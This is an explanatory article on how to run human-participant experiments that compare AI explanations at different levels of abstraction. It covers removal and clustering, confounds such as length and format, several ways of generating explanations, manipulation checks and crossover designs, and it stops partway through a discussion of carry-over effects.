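# Testing explanations at different levels of abstraction with human participants

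## What it means for explanations to differ in abstraction

Automated systems now drive cars and screen loan applications, and the people affected often want to know why a system did what it did. Explainable AI is the field that develops ways to tell them. An explanation can list each step that led to a decision, or it can drop and merge steps until one short reason remains. To find out which serves people better, researchers give them explanations of the same decisions at different levels of detail and measure the effects. Such experiments are rare relative to the amount of work on explanation. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7 per cent) reported any kind of study with people.

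### One decision at three levels

Take a self-driving car that comes to a stop in traffic. A voice in the cabin could give the passenger any of these reasons:

- "Stopping because a cyclist stopped on my lane."
- "Stopping because a vehicle is ahead."
- "Stopping because the road is blocked."

The cyclist sentence comes almost word for word from *A Transparency Paradox?* by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who played spoken explanations to 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. For one ride, they made the wording vaguer and called every moving thing except pedestrians a "vehicle", even bicycles, which gives something like the second sentence. "The road is blocked" is broader still, since it could also describe a road with a fallen tree across it.

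Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information, in an intelligible form, that gives a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. Because it can give only part of a reason, an explanation can leave things out. A description of a car's stop might include the weather and the colour of a cyclist's jacket, but an explanation needs only what bears on why the car stopped.

An explanation's level of abstraction is how much detail it leaves out or groups together, compared with another explanation of the same decision. Two operations raise it: removal, which leaves out a detail, and clustering, which replaces several details with one broader item. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, illustrate both with a toy program that decides whether a flower has a scent. All the flowers in their example have spiky leaves,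 so the leaves cannot help to tell scented flowers from unscented ones, and removal can drop them from the explanation. Flowers that grow in water and flowers that grow in mud both count as needing water, so clustering can replace either habitat with "water or mud". In the car example, changing "cyclist" to "vehicle" clusters bicycles with cars and motorbikes, and dropping the word "stopped" is a removal.

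Abstraction is relative, because the definition compares one explanation with another. "A vehicle is ahead" is more abstract than an explanation that mentions a cyclist, but more specific than one that mentions only a blocked road. Some pairs of explanations can't be ordered. "A cyclist is ahead" includes the cyclist but omits the stopping, while "a vehicle stopped on my lane" does the reverse, so neither is more abstract. An experimenter who wants every level to be ordered has to derive each explanation from the one a level below it.

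Counting causes does not solve this problem. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) treat an explanation as more abstract when it contains fewer causes. They simplified the explanations of a reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing, removing one type of causal information at a time. Counting suits their case because each step removes information, but it would make all three sentences about the car equally abstract, since each contains one cause.

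"Abstract" has two meanings that can be confused. *Beyond concreteness* (Bolognesi, 2025) distinguishes abstract as the opposite of specific (animal versus fish) from abstract as the opposite of concrete (beauty versus necklace). A tree and a black oak are equally concrete, but the oak is more specific. Levels of explanation differ in how specific they are. For example, a cyclist and a vehicle are both concrete, so concreteness does not separate an explanation that mentions one from an explanation that mentions the other.

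Evidence on single words gives some reason to doubt that more general wording is easier. In *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*, Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi (2025) asked people to decide whether Italian words named something concrete or abstract, and people answered faster for specific words than for general ones. Bolognesi notes that this advantage did not appear when people only had to say whether a string of letters was a real word. Single words are very different from explanations, so this is only weak evidence, but an experimenter should not assume that the broader sentence is easier.

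### Properties that travel with abstraction

Explanations that differ in abstraction usually differ in other ways too, and readers may be responding to one of those differences. Researchers call a property a confound if it varies along with the level of abstraction and could itself cause the result.

Length is the most obvious property that tends to vary with abstraction. More abstract explanations tend to be shorter, but they need not be: "water or mud" is more abstract than "water" but has more words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models with explanations of varying length. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old by now, but the finding is about the readers.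 Comparing a long, detailed text with a short, abstract one therefore risks measuring this effect of length by accident.

Completeness is how much of the system's behaviour an explanation covers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, sums it up as "the whole truth". A very specific explanation can be incomplete. In the driving simulator, the car sometimes stopped for a road user standing in its lane and sometimes changed lane instead, but the voice gave the same kind of reason for both, that something had "stopped on my lane". A passenger who hears about the cyclist knows what was in the way but not why the car didn't change lane. Conversely, the flower explanation is more abstract without the spiky leaves but still accounts for the classification of every flower in the set.

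Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system did, or "nothing but the truth" in the same review. A specific reason can be unfaithful. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a road test in which a car stopped next to a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the cause, but according to the explanation method, the car seemed to be detecting a stopped vehicle that was not there. The specific explanation "it stopped for the cone" was therefore probably wrong, while the vaguer "it stopped for something it detected" would have been right.

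An explanation can also be faithful to the system but false about the road. On one simulator ride, the voice announced a van when a car was ahead. The announcement faithfully reported what the simulated perception system had registered, but it was wrong about the traffic. Saying "vehicle" would have hidden the mistake. Because broad terms can be wrong in fewer ways, it is hard to change the level of abstraction while holding visible errors constant.

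In *Too much, too little, or just right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues studied how the completeness and soundness of explanations shaped people's understanding of how an intelligent agent works. Soundness is their term for something close to faithfulness. Their findings suggested that completeness mattered more. If so, a removal that makes an explanation less complete may do more harm than a small inaccuracy. The study covered one kind of agent more than a decade ago, and its findings don't directly apply to removals that leave completeness intact.

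More detailed explanations often use more technical vocabulary. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts explanations into coarse ones, which anyone can follow because they avoid deep technical information, and fine ones, which go down to the individual weights and activations of a neural network. This distinction is sensible for matching explanations to audiences, but an experiment that used it as a scale would vary detail and vocabulary together. "Bicycle-class object, zero velocity, ego lane" (where "ego" is engineers' shorthand for the car itself) contains no more detail than the cyclist sentence, but most passengers would find it much harder to understand. If "the road is blocked" did better than that version in a test, the reason might be its plain English rather than its lower level of detail.

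Explanations can differ in format while carrying the same information. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. People saw advice on which settings to change as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, all with the same content. Each format helped compared with no explanation, and the three helped about equally. The choice of format therefore seems to matter little for a task like this one, but a study that compares a detailed chart with an abstract sentence still can't attribute a difference in results to detail, because the format differs too.

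### Why the text alone cannot settle the best level

Counting the words or causes in an explanation requires no human participants, but the counts do not show whether readers have what they need. A passenger who wonders whether to expect a delay can quickly understand "The road is blocked" and may need nothing more. An engineer checking whether the car recognises bicycles learns nothing from the same explanation.

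Or suppose the passenger wants to predict what the car will do next time, and the car stops for anything on wheels in its lane but drives over flat cardboard. Then "a vehicle is ahead" suggests the right rule, "a cyclist" suggests one that is too narrow, and "the road is blocked" suggests one that is too wide. The middle level works best because of how this car behaves and what this passenger wants to do, and the explanation itself contains neither fact.

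The natural level of detail also depends on the reader's expertise. Bolognesi points out that dog breeders recognise a beagle as readily as other people recognise a dog. Blom and colleagues tested their explanations on 123 members of the public and five industry experts. People generally preferred the more complex versions but wanted the low-level logical steps removed, even though the system had used every one of them. The experts could also do without the background knowledge. Five experts are too few to establish much, but this difference is unsurprising.

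*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) comes closer to calculating the answer. The researchers gave each abstract explanation a complexity value and a distortion value, then tested whether complexity correlated with people's workload and distortion with their understanding. Understanding fell as distortion rose, but the researchers still needed participants to find that out, and the values don't determine how much understanding a given reader should give up for an easier read.

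In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people preferred summaries because they found them comfortable, but the researchers note, "Ease of use does not mean adequacy." However, detailed explanations given all at once did not consistently lead people to better critiques than summaries did.

### Four outcomes

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles on user studies and distinguished measures of the explanation itself from measures of its effects on people. Experimenters who study abstraction mainly measure the effects, usually comprehension, ease of use and trust. Many also ask about satisfaction.

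Comprehension is what a person can correctly work out after reading an explanation, so researchers score it from performance rather than from the person's opinion of the text. Ease of use is how quickly and with how little effort a person can use the explanation for a task, and it can be high even when the person's conclusions are wrong. Trust is whether people count on the system or its explanation, as shown by what they say (self-reported trust) or how often they act on the system's output (reliance). Someone may understand a car's decision perfectly and trust the car less because of it. Satisfaction is a person's rating of how good, complete or helpful an explanation is, and it can be high even when the person has learned nothing from the explanation.

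Saribatur and colleagues had 99 people study explained examples of plants and mushrooms and then classify new ones without explanations. People who had read clustered explanations made fewer mistakes than people who had read the full ones. Those whose explanations combined clustering with removal were also faster. But the groups did not differ in how useful they rated the explanations, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed either effect.

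People can feel that they understand less even as their understanding improves. *Information That Matters* (2024) cites earlier research in which this happened when people gained information, probably because they had noticed how much they did not know.

People can also perform well with an explanation and still misplace their trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports accuracy separately from false trust, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem, accuracy was similar with a summary of the model's reasoning (79.2 per cent) and with one other type of explanation (76.9 per cent). False trust was 21.4 per cent with the summary and 33.3 per cent with the other explanation.

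### The vocabulary of experiments

A condition is one of the versions of an experience that an experimenter compares. The plant experiment had four: full explanations, clustered ones, ones with details removed, and ones with both changes. Each participant saw only one kind, which makes it a between-participants design. Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, so that if one condition had more people who were quick or interested in plants, this would be due only to chance.

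In a within-participants design, each person goes through all the conditions. Omeiza and colleagues gave every passenger three simulated rides, one with abstract explanations and two with specific ones, and varied the order. This design lets researchers compare each passenger's responses across conditions, which helps when the sample is small. However, one ride can affect how passengers respond to the next. This can invalidate a test of comprehension, because a person who has learned a rule from one explanation cannot unlearn it before reading another.

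Experimenters mostly use rating scales to measure feelings and opinions. A participant reads a statement such as "the explanation was useful" and picks a number, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same average, even if the conditions make no difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the conditions make no difference. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called statistically significant. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that choose actions from their beliefs, desires and intentions. For one system, median trust was 3.17 with a full explanation and 3.33 with none. The difference was not significant, so it is no evidence that explanations reduce trust, but it also does not prove that they leave trust unchanged.

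An effect size measures how big a difference is, which statistical significance does not. On the simulator ride with abstract explanations, passengers' average anxiety was 2.81 on a seven-point scale. On one of the rides with specific explanations, it was 3.93, a significant difference (p = 0.003). The simplest effect size is the gap between the two averages, 1.12 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the ratings, gives about 0.7, which can be compared with results on other scales.

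The large and significant rise in anxiety on that second ride probably came from the mistakes that the detail exposed, and detail by itself seems to have had little effect. Of the 24 specific explanations on that ride, 12 contained a perception error, such as mentioning a cyclist where there was a pedestrian. On the other specific ride, only one explanation in 22 was wrong, and average anxiety was 2.79, practically the same as with the abstract wording.

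## Producing the explanations to be compared

Deriving the more abstract explanations from one full explanation by a fixed procedure is safer than writing a long one and a short one by hand, because freely written texts differ in many ways at once. Several such procedures exist, and they suit different kinds of system.

### Removal and clustering in a logic program

Saribatur and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a person writes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. The rules stay the same from case to case, while a list of facts describes each case. From the rules and facts, the solver computes an answer set, which lists everything that holds in that case, including the facts it started from.

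Their flower program has three rules:

- A flower needs water if it grows in water.
- A flower needs water if it grows in mud.
- A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves.

The program comes with three flowers, all with spiky leaves. The water and sand flowers have large heads, and the mud flower has a small one. Only the water flower has a scent, because the mud flower's head is too small and the sand flower doesn't need water.

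To make the program more abstract, the researchers define a mapping, m, that replaces some of its terms. Removal maps a term to "true", so that it drops out of every rule. Clustering maps several terms to a single new one. In the flower example, m turns "spiky" into "true" and turns both "water" and "mud" into "water or mud". Two rules are left:

- A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.
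- A flower has a scent if it needs water and has a head larger than its leaves.

The mapping is acceptable only if the abstracted program gives matching answers. Let P be the original program, F the facts of one case, χ (the Greek letter chi) the set of all cases under consideration, and AS the answer sets that the solver finds. For every F in χ, the following must hold:

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

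The symbol ∪ means "together with". On the left, the solver runs on the full program, and m then abstracts the answer. On the right, m first abstracts the program and the facts, and the solver then runs on the abstracted versions. Both sides must give the same result.

The full program derives that the water flower needs water and has a scent. Abstracting this answer leaves "water or mud", "large head", "needs water" and "scent". The solver reaches the same answer by the other route, starting from "water or mud" and "large head" and using the two remaining rules to add "needs water" and "scent". Both routes also give the same result for the mud flower, which needs water but has no scent, and for the sand flower, which has neither property.

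The condition is easy to break. If m merged sand with water and mud, the abstracted program would give the sand flower a scent that it doesn't have. The condition would also break if someone added a flower that grows in water and has smooth leaves and a large head. The full program would give this flower no scent, but the abstracted program would give it one, because the abstraction removed the rule about spiky leaves. "Spiky" is therefore irrelevant only for a particular set of cases.

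An experimenter who wants to test people on new flowers must include those flowers in χ. Otherwise an explanation could be correct for every example people study but wrong for the ones they have to judge. Saribatur and colleagues avoided this by computing which details were irrelevant over all eight specimens in each of their three domains (flowers, mushrooms and cacti). In each domain, they used two specimens for learning and six for the test. In earlier formal work, answers had to match under any possible extension of the program, which Saribatur and colleagues considered too restrictive for applications.

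The explanations come from xclingo, a tool that traces which rules and facts led to a conclusion. For the water flower, the full trace includes the spiky leaves and the water habitat, while the abstracted trace omits the leaves and gives the habitat as "water or mud". In the cactus domain, the full explanation for slow growth includes the irrelevant details "many arms" and "few spines", even though the rule accepts any number of arms and spines.

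The most abstract of the four versions in the experiment uses both removal and clustering. The versions that use only one of these operations can't be ranked against each other by abstraction, so the four versions don't form a single scale.

Saribatur and colleagues wrote the cluster as a list ("water or mud") without naming it, for example as "wet habitat". They cite earlier research in which such lists did not necessarily bring the broader concept to mind. A named cluster might therefore affect readers differently, even though the logic is identical.

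### Simplifying a proof

When a system reaches its conclusion through a chain of inferences, an experimenter can shorten the chain. The reasoning system that Blom and colleagues studied, which is called Consensus, records each conclusion as a proof. They sort its contents into four kinds: told knowledge (what a person reported to the system), background knowledge (what it already had about the domain), inference rules, and inferred knowledge (what it derived by applying the rules). They then apply up to three simplifying rules:

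- Flatten logic deletes restatements ("we were told X, therefore X") and steps that only join facts with "and".
- Flatten rules deletes the inference rules that connect premises to a conclusion.
- Filter knowledge deletes background knowledge and other items that seem less relevant.

One of their proofs, slightly shortened here, ends with the conclusion that a ship called the Sea Witch is probably fishing illegally. An exclusive economic zone is an area of sea where one country controls the fishing.

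| Line of the proof | Kind | Deleted by |
|---|---|---|
| The Maritime Authority reports that the ship is sending a false identity number | Told | – |
| The ship is sending a false identity number | Restatement | Flatten logic |
| An air patrol reports the ship in the Norfolk Island fishery | Told | – |
| The ship is in the Norfolk Island fishery | Restatement | Flatten logic |
| The fishery is an exclusive economic zone | Background | Filter knowledge |
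| The ship is in the fishery, and the fishery is an exclusive economic zone | Joining step | Flatten logic |
| All of these facts hold together | Joining step | Flatten logic |
| A ship that sends a false number in such a zone is probably fishing illegally | Inference rule | Flatten rules |

*Flatten logic* halves the proof without losing any information. Applying *flatten rules* next leaves the reader to work out why a false number in an economic zone suggests illegal fishing. *Filter knowledge* then leaves only two reports, that the ship is sending a false number and that a patrol saw it in the fishery. A coastguard officer could fill the gaps, but many other readers could not.

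If the experimenter applies the rules in sequence, the levels have a clear order because each version comes from the one below it. Blom and colleagues always started with *flatten logic*, which removes what is least likely to help a reader. For some versions, they then skipped *flatten rules* and went straight to *filter knowledge*. A version with only the inference rules removed and a version with only the background removed are again impossible to order.

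The procedure is supposed to let a reader still reach the conclusion from the shorter version. This guarantee is weaker than the one for logic programs because it depends on what the reader can fill in, and the published examples do not always meet it. In a prediction of asthma attacks during a thunderstorm, filter knowledge deleted the forecast of high humidity, but the inference rule, shown in another version of the same explanation, requires high humidity as well as lightning and pollen. In a heatwave prediction, it deleted the statement that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which few readers would need. Deciding what is "less relevant" takes judgement, so an experimenter who uses filter knowledge should check every deletion against the inference rule.

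### Grouping by bits and error

Some systems have no symbolic rules or proofs to simplify. A robot that crosses a grid to collect points may have only a reward function, which assigns a value to every square. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah explain such functions by grouping squares. They choose the groups with the information bottleneck, a method that weighs how detailed a grouping is against how much it reveals about the reward.

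Complexity is the mutual information between a square and its group, or how many bits the group's label provides about which square it is. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each square belongs to exactly one group, the formula is:

complexity = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability that a square falls in group z, and the sum runs over all the groups. Distortion is the mean squared difference between a square's true reward and its group's average reward, which is the best prediction for someone who knows only the group.

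Take four equally likely squares, A, B, C and D, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| Grouping | Complexity | Best predictions | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A with B, C with D | 1 bit | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| A with C, B with D | 1 bit | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each square alone | 2 bits | 0, 0, 1 and 1 | 0 |

If all four squares share a group, its label provides no information about which square is meant. The best prediction is then 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, giving a squared error of 0.25. Splitting the squares by reward takes one bit and removes the error. Pairing A with C and B with D also takes one bit but leaves the error at 0.25, since each pair contains one 0 and one 1. Putting each square in its own group needs a second bit and is no more accurate than splitting by reward.

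Complexity depends on how evenly the squares are divided among the groups, as well as on the number of groups. Putting A, B and C together and leaving D alone also makes two groups, but the complexity is only 0.81 bits because most squares have the same label.

The example shows that an experimenter can vary detail and accuracy separately. The good split is less detailed than the four separate squares but equally accurate, and it is more accurate than the bad split but equally detailed. If people did worse with the bad split than with the good one, the amount of detail could not be the reason.

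To select a grouping, the information bottleneck maximises the following quantity:

I(reward; group) − β × I(square; group)

The first term is the number of bits that the group provides about the reward, the second is the complexity, and β is the penalty for each bit of complexity. In the example, the good split scores 1 − β, the four separate squares score 1 − 2β, the single group scores 0 and the bad split scores −β. The good split scores highest when β is between 0 and 1, and the single group does when β is above 1. Raising β gradually produces a series of coarser groupings.

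Sanneman and colleagues did this with a software package called embo for grids of 25 squares and for a chart of colours. To get groupings that were as complex as the best ones but less accurate, they gave the method the wrong target. On one grid, the reward fell with distance from a particular square, but they grouped the squares by horizontal position, which gave vertical strips. In the colour task, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, but they grouped the colours by the amount of red. Three targets and five levels of complexity gave 15 possible explanations in each domain, ranging from one group to eight, and their tests with people relied on this spread.

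The method requires the true reward function, which is often unavailable for complicated systems, and exact computation becomes slow as the number of squares grows. The groups also have no names. Sanneman and colleagues could show them as heat maps, but a spoken explanation would need a phrase for each group, and there may be no natural phrase for a group of scattered squares.

### Letting the user set the level

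*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) presents a program that lets people adjust the level of abstraction themselves. The user asks a question about a trained model, such as when it usually moves at low speed, and gets an answer made up of phrases like "pole angle high". The user can then request a more abstract or a less abstract answer.

Fanoos divides the model's possible inputs into boxes, each a range of values for every input variable, such as an angle between 10 and 20 degrees and a speed between 0 and 1. The program computes which outputs each box can lead to, keeps the boxes relevant to the question, and searches a list of ready-made phrases for those that describe them. If no phrase fits, it prints the numerical range. A request for more abstraction typically leads to larger boxes, which need fewer phrases. The answer covers every relevant situation, though it may also cover some irrelevant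 ones. Full coverage doesn't apply to questions about what "usually" happens, which rely on sampling.

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on a controller that balances a two-part pendulum on a cart and on a model that predicts a computer's processor usage. They ran more than 130 interactions without human participants, using randomly generated questions and requests, and checked automatically whether the answers changed in the requested direction. After a request for more abstraction, the number of boxes fell by a median of 16 for the pendulum and 8,678 for the processor model. The number of alternatives listed in the answer fell by a median of 2.5 and 7.5 respectively.

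Bayani and Mitsch also labelled each phrase as more or less abstract, to see whether the wording shifted too. The share of more abstract phrases rose by a median of 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the pendulum, but by only 0.014 for the processor model. They treat these labels cautiously, since a description built from abstract parts may not be abstract as a whole. The checks therefore show that the answers became shorter and coarser, but not that a person would find them more abstract, let alone easier.

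The answers also make less tidy experimental material than the versions of a flower explanation. An automatic check compared the answers before and after each request and measured what share of the phrases in the answer with fewer phrases also appeared in the other. For requests for more abstraction, the median was 71 per cent for the processor model and 25 per cent for the pendulum. The answer with fewer phrases thus typically contained some that the other lacked, so Fanoos had not simply removed details. The new phrases are also not guaranteed to be clusterings of the old ones.

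Letting participants choose the level of detail also makes the levels harder to compare. People who choose the detailed answer may be more curious or more expert, and either trait could explain a better score. Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the answers in advance and assigning them at random.

### Levels written by language models

A language model can write an explanation at any requested level in seconds, but research suggests that requesting a level does not guarantee getting it. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) compiled 13,392 "why" questions and had models answer each one for three audiences: adults with an elementary-school, a high-school and a graduate education. For 400 of the questions, three people read each of GPT-4's answers without knowing the intended audience and judged which of the three audiences it suited. The majority judgment counted.

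People's judgements of an answer's level matched its intended audience only about half the time, compared with a third by random guessing. They judged most of the answers to be high-school level. For 40 questions, the researchers also collected answers for each audience from websites by hand, and people's judgements matched the intended audience for 79 per cent of those.

Joshi and colleagues tried a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and some small models, so the match rate is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But any model could have the same problem, and their method of detecting it works for all models.

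Their measurements of the texts also show that asking for a different level changes several features of an answer at once. From the elementary to the graduate level, GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 4.6 sentences to 8.5. The share of words outside a list of the 2,000 most common English words rose from 43 to 55 per cent, and the share of answers that described how something happens, rather than what it is for, rose from 55 to 64 per cent. Joshi and colleagues had tried to limit differences in style by telling the models not to add ornamental words, because GPT-4 tended to put details like "playing in the park" into the elementary answers.

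Educational level is different from level of abstraction, since a text for graduates can be very general and a text for children can be full of particulars. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) has a similar limitation for experimenters. Its highest level uses language models to make explanations accessible to non-experts and society at large. This is a sensible aim for a product, but it changes the audience along with the level of detail.

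It seems better to decide an explanation's content first and use the language model only for the wording. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, though they don't vary the level of abstraction. They build a simpler, readable model of an agent's behaviour from records of what it did in which situations, then use this model to guide the language model's text, aiming to keep the language model from inventing reasons. In an experiment on abstraction, the list of facts left by removal or clustering could guide the language model in the same way, with one list for each level.

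Language models can also perform the abstraction itself. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) gives a model a detailed planning problem in a formal language, a short description of the domain and the purpose of the abstraction. The model writes a more abstract version of the domain and the problem. Stating the purpose is a good idea because the best level of abstraction depends on it. The output is a formal specification for planning software, so someone would still have to turn it into an explanation and test that with people.

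### Ruling out other differences

However the versions are produced, the experimenter should check whether they differ in length, accuracy, vocabulary, format or how much of the information required for the task they give, since these are likely confounds.

Length is the hardest to avoid, because removal always shortens a text. One blizzard prediction by Blom and colleagues runs to twelve sentences and a footnote without simplification, but only one sentence with flatten logic and flatten rules applied. Most of the difference is repetition, since flatten logic alone reduces it to two sentences and a footnote with the same information. An experiment can control for this by including both the original and the version with only flatten logic applied. Any difference between those two comes from length and repetition, and the experimenter can compare it with the effect of removing information.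 Clustering is easier to handle because it can replace "cyclist" with "vehicle" without changing the word count.

An experimenter needs to check every version for accuracy. One way is to use each version to predict the system's output on all the test cases and count the errors, similar to the distortion measure for groupings. Counting the errors that a reader could notice is also useful, because broad wording can hide a mistake that specific wording exposes.

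The word-list measure of vocabulary that Joshi and colleagues used takes minutes to compute. If the detailed version contains more uncommon words, the experimenter can replace them with plain ones or define them for all participants before the task. Readability formulas are less useful. Joshi and colleagues found that average reading-ease scores differed between GPT-4's three levels as intended, but the scores of individual texts overlapped heavily, with most falling between high-school and college difficulty.

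*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) records an explanation's format separately from how a system generates it, what type it is and whether the user can interact with it. Experiments do not always separate these features. Blom and colleagues put the inference rules in footnotes, so "flatten rules" removed both the rules and the footnotes. Some versions without the rules also lacked the closing sentence that stated the conclusion. One participant comparing two explanations of a fog forecast mentioned that sentence as an advantage.

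Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, show how a difference in format can be mistaken for a difference in content. They explained predictions from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They used two explanation methods, Occlusion-1 and SHAP. Occlusion-1 resets one feature of the patient at a time to a healthy baseline and measures how much the predicted risk changes. For a fictitious 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9 per cent, it attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing. SHAP averages the effect of each feature over many combinations of the others, which is harder to put into words.

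Participants saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text. Every version showed six features, so the amount of detail was about the same. The participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10. When the researchers pooled the two Occlusion-1 formats, members of the public rated that method 0.45 points higher than SHAP (p = 0.001). The text format, rather than Occlusion-1's simpler content, seems to account for nearly all of this difference. When both methods were shown as charts, their ratings differed by only 0.04 points (p = 0.847), whereas the Occlusion-1 text was rated 0.80 points higher than the SHAP chart (p = 0.001).

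The medical students' ratings fit this account less well. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart 0.51 points above the SHAP chart, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). They rated the Occlusion-1 text and chart about equally. Content may have mattered more to them, though the sample was small.

A text version of SHAP would have completed the design by showing each method in each format. Rago and colleagues left it out because they could not see how to write one that was both readable and true to the method. In an experiment on abstraction, if one level can't appear in a certain format, the simplest solution is to drop that format for all levels. Small differences in layout also matter, such as the SHAP charts marking features that lowered the risk in blue and the Occlusion-1 charts marking them in green.

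Finally, an explanation may contain or lack information that participants need for the test, sometimes in a way that is easy to miss. "Water or mud" is more abstract than "water", but it also reveals that mud counts just as much. Someone who reads the full explanation of the water flower learns only that growing in water counts. If the test includes a flower that grows in mud, people who read the clustered explanation already have part of the answer, while people who read the full version have it only if the examples covered both habitats. This might be one reason why people who read clustered explanations later made fewer mistakes.

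The experimenter can check whether a perfectly attentive reader could answer each test question from each version. Performance on questions that can be answered from every version shows whether abstraction makes information easier to use. Questions that can be answered from only one version belong in a separate analysis, because performance on them mostly reflects which information the experimenter included.

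### Checking that readers notice the difference

Readers may not notice the difference that an experimenter intended between two explanations, and a manipulation check tests whether they do. Joshi and colleagues' study of intended and perceived audiences is a good model. There, people who don't know the intended level read each text and say which level they think it has. An experimenter can run such a check on a few dozen people before the main study, and rewrite or drop the texts that fail.

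During their study, Blom and colleagues showed participants two versions side by side and asked whether the longer one contained helpful information that the shorter one lacked. When the versions differed only by flatten logic, 65 per cent said it did not, which is reasonable because that rule cuts only repetition and joining steps. But when the versions differed by filter knowledge, about 75 per cent said the same, even though the shorter version left out a piece of information. If most readers see no difference between two levels, finding no difference in their performance means little. However, a participant who noticed the extra line but thought it useless would also have said no, so it would be clearer to ask separately whether the longer version had more information and whether that information helped.

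Rago and colleagues tested whether people understood what the numbers in an explanation meant. Participants chose among four definitions of the percentages, and members of the public did not reliably do better than chance for either SHAP or Occlusion-1. Many may have seen both methods' charts simply as bars showing which symptoms mattered, which could be why the charts got such similar ratings. Most participants could name the most important feature, so they had been paying attention, but an attention check can't replace a manipulation check.

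A manipulation check can also succeed for the wrong reason. In Joshi and colleagues' study, people's judgements of the level were associated with estimated reading time and the share of uncommon words. If raters only say how "detailed" or "advanced" a text seems, they may be responding to its length or vocabulary, which are confounds the experimenter wants to exclude. It is safer to ask about content. For example, after hearing why a car stopped, people could say whether the explanation specified what kind of road user was ahead. They should answer yes if they heard "cyclist" and no if they heard "vehicle". In the main study, this question should come after the other measures so that it doesn't draw attention to the detail during the task.

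## Choosing the participants, the task and the order of presentation

Once readers can tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to decide who takes part, which explanations each participant reads and what they do with them. Any of these choices can bias the result towards one level of abstraction.

### One level, every level or two side by side

The cleanest arrangement gives each participant explanations at only one level, as Saribatur and colleagues did, so that nobody reads the abstract version with the detailed one in mind. However, differences in ability between participants then make the comparison less precise, and the study needs more participants. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, compared two versions of a tool that explains security warnings to programmers. They estimated that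 giving each person only one version would have required about twice as many participants, more than they could recruit.

A crossover is a within-participants design in which people go through the conditions in different orders. Researchers often use it when participants are scarce. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments, half of which had 21 participants or fewer.

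The problem with a crossover is carry-over, the influence of the first condition on the second. In a drug trial, researchers can wait until the first drug has left the body, but participants can't unlearn an explanation. If a passenger hears "a cyclist stopped on my lane" and then, for the same stop, "a vehicle is ahead", the passenger already knows that the vehicle is a bicycle. When the experimenter asks what was in the way, the passenger will answer correctly, and the experimenter will credit the abstract explanation with what the passenger learned from the detailed one. In the opposite order, hearing "vehicle" first helps little with "cyclist".

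Experimenters usually respond by counterbalancing, so that half the participants start with each version. This takes care of anything that affects both orders equally, such as practice or tiredness. If practice adds five points to everyone's second score, both averages rise by 2.5 points and the difference between them stays the same. Counterbalancing does not take care of carry-over that runs mainly in one direction. Suppose people would score 70 per cent with the detailed version and 50 per cent with the abstract one, but those who have already read the detailed version also score 70 per cent with the abstract one:

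| Order | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, then abstract | Detailed: 70 | Abstract: 70 |
| Abstract, then detailed | Abstract: 50 | Detailed: 70 |

The detailed version averages 70 and the abstract one 60, so half of the true difference has disappeared.

The data from such an experiment often can't show whether this has happened. As *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) points out, carry-over may look the same as two other effects: a difference between the two order groups, or a condition that works better in one session than in the other. A preliminary study by Johnson and colleagues ran into this difficulty. Twenty people judged from screenshots whether security warnings were real, using an early version of the explanation tool and an existing tool called Qodana. The average share of correct judgements was:

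| Order | Early version | Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Early version first | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qodana first | 0.30 | 0.24 |

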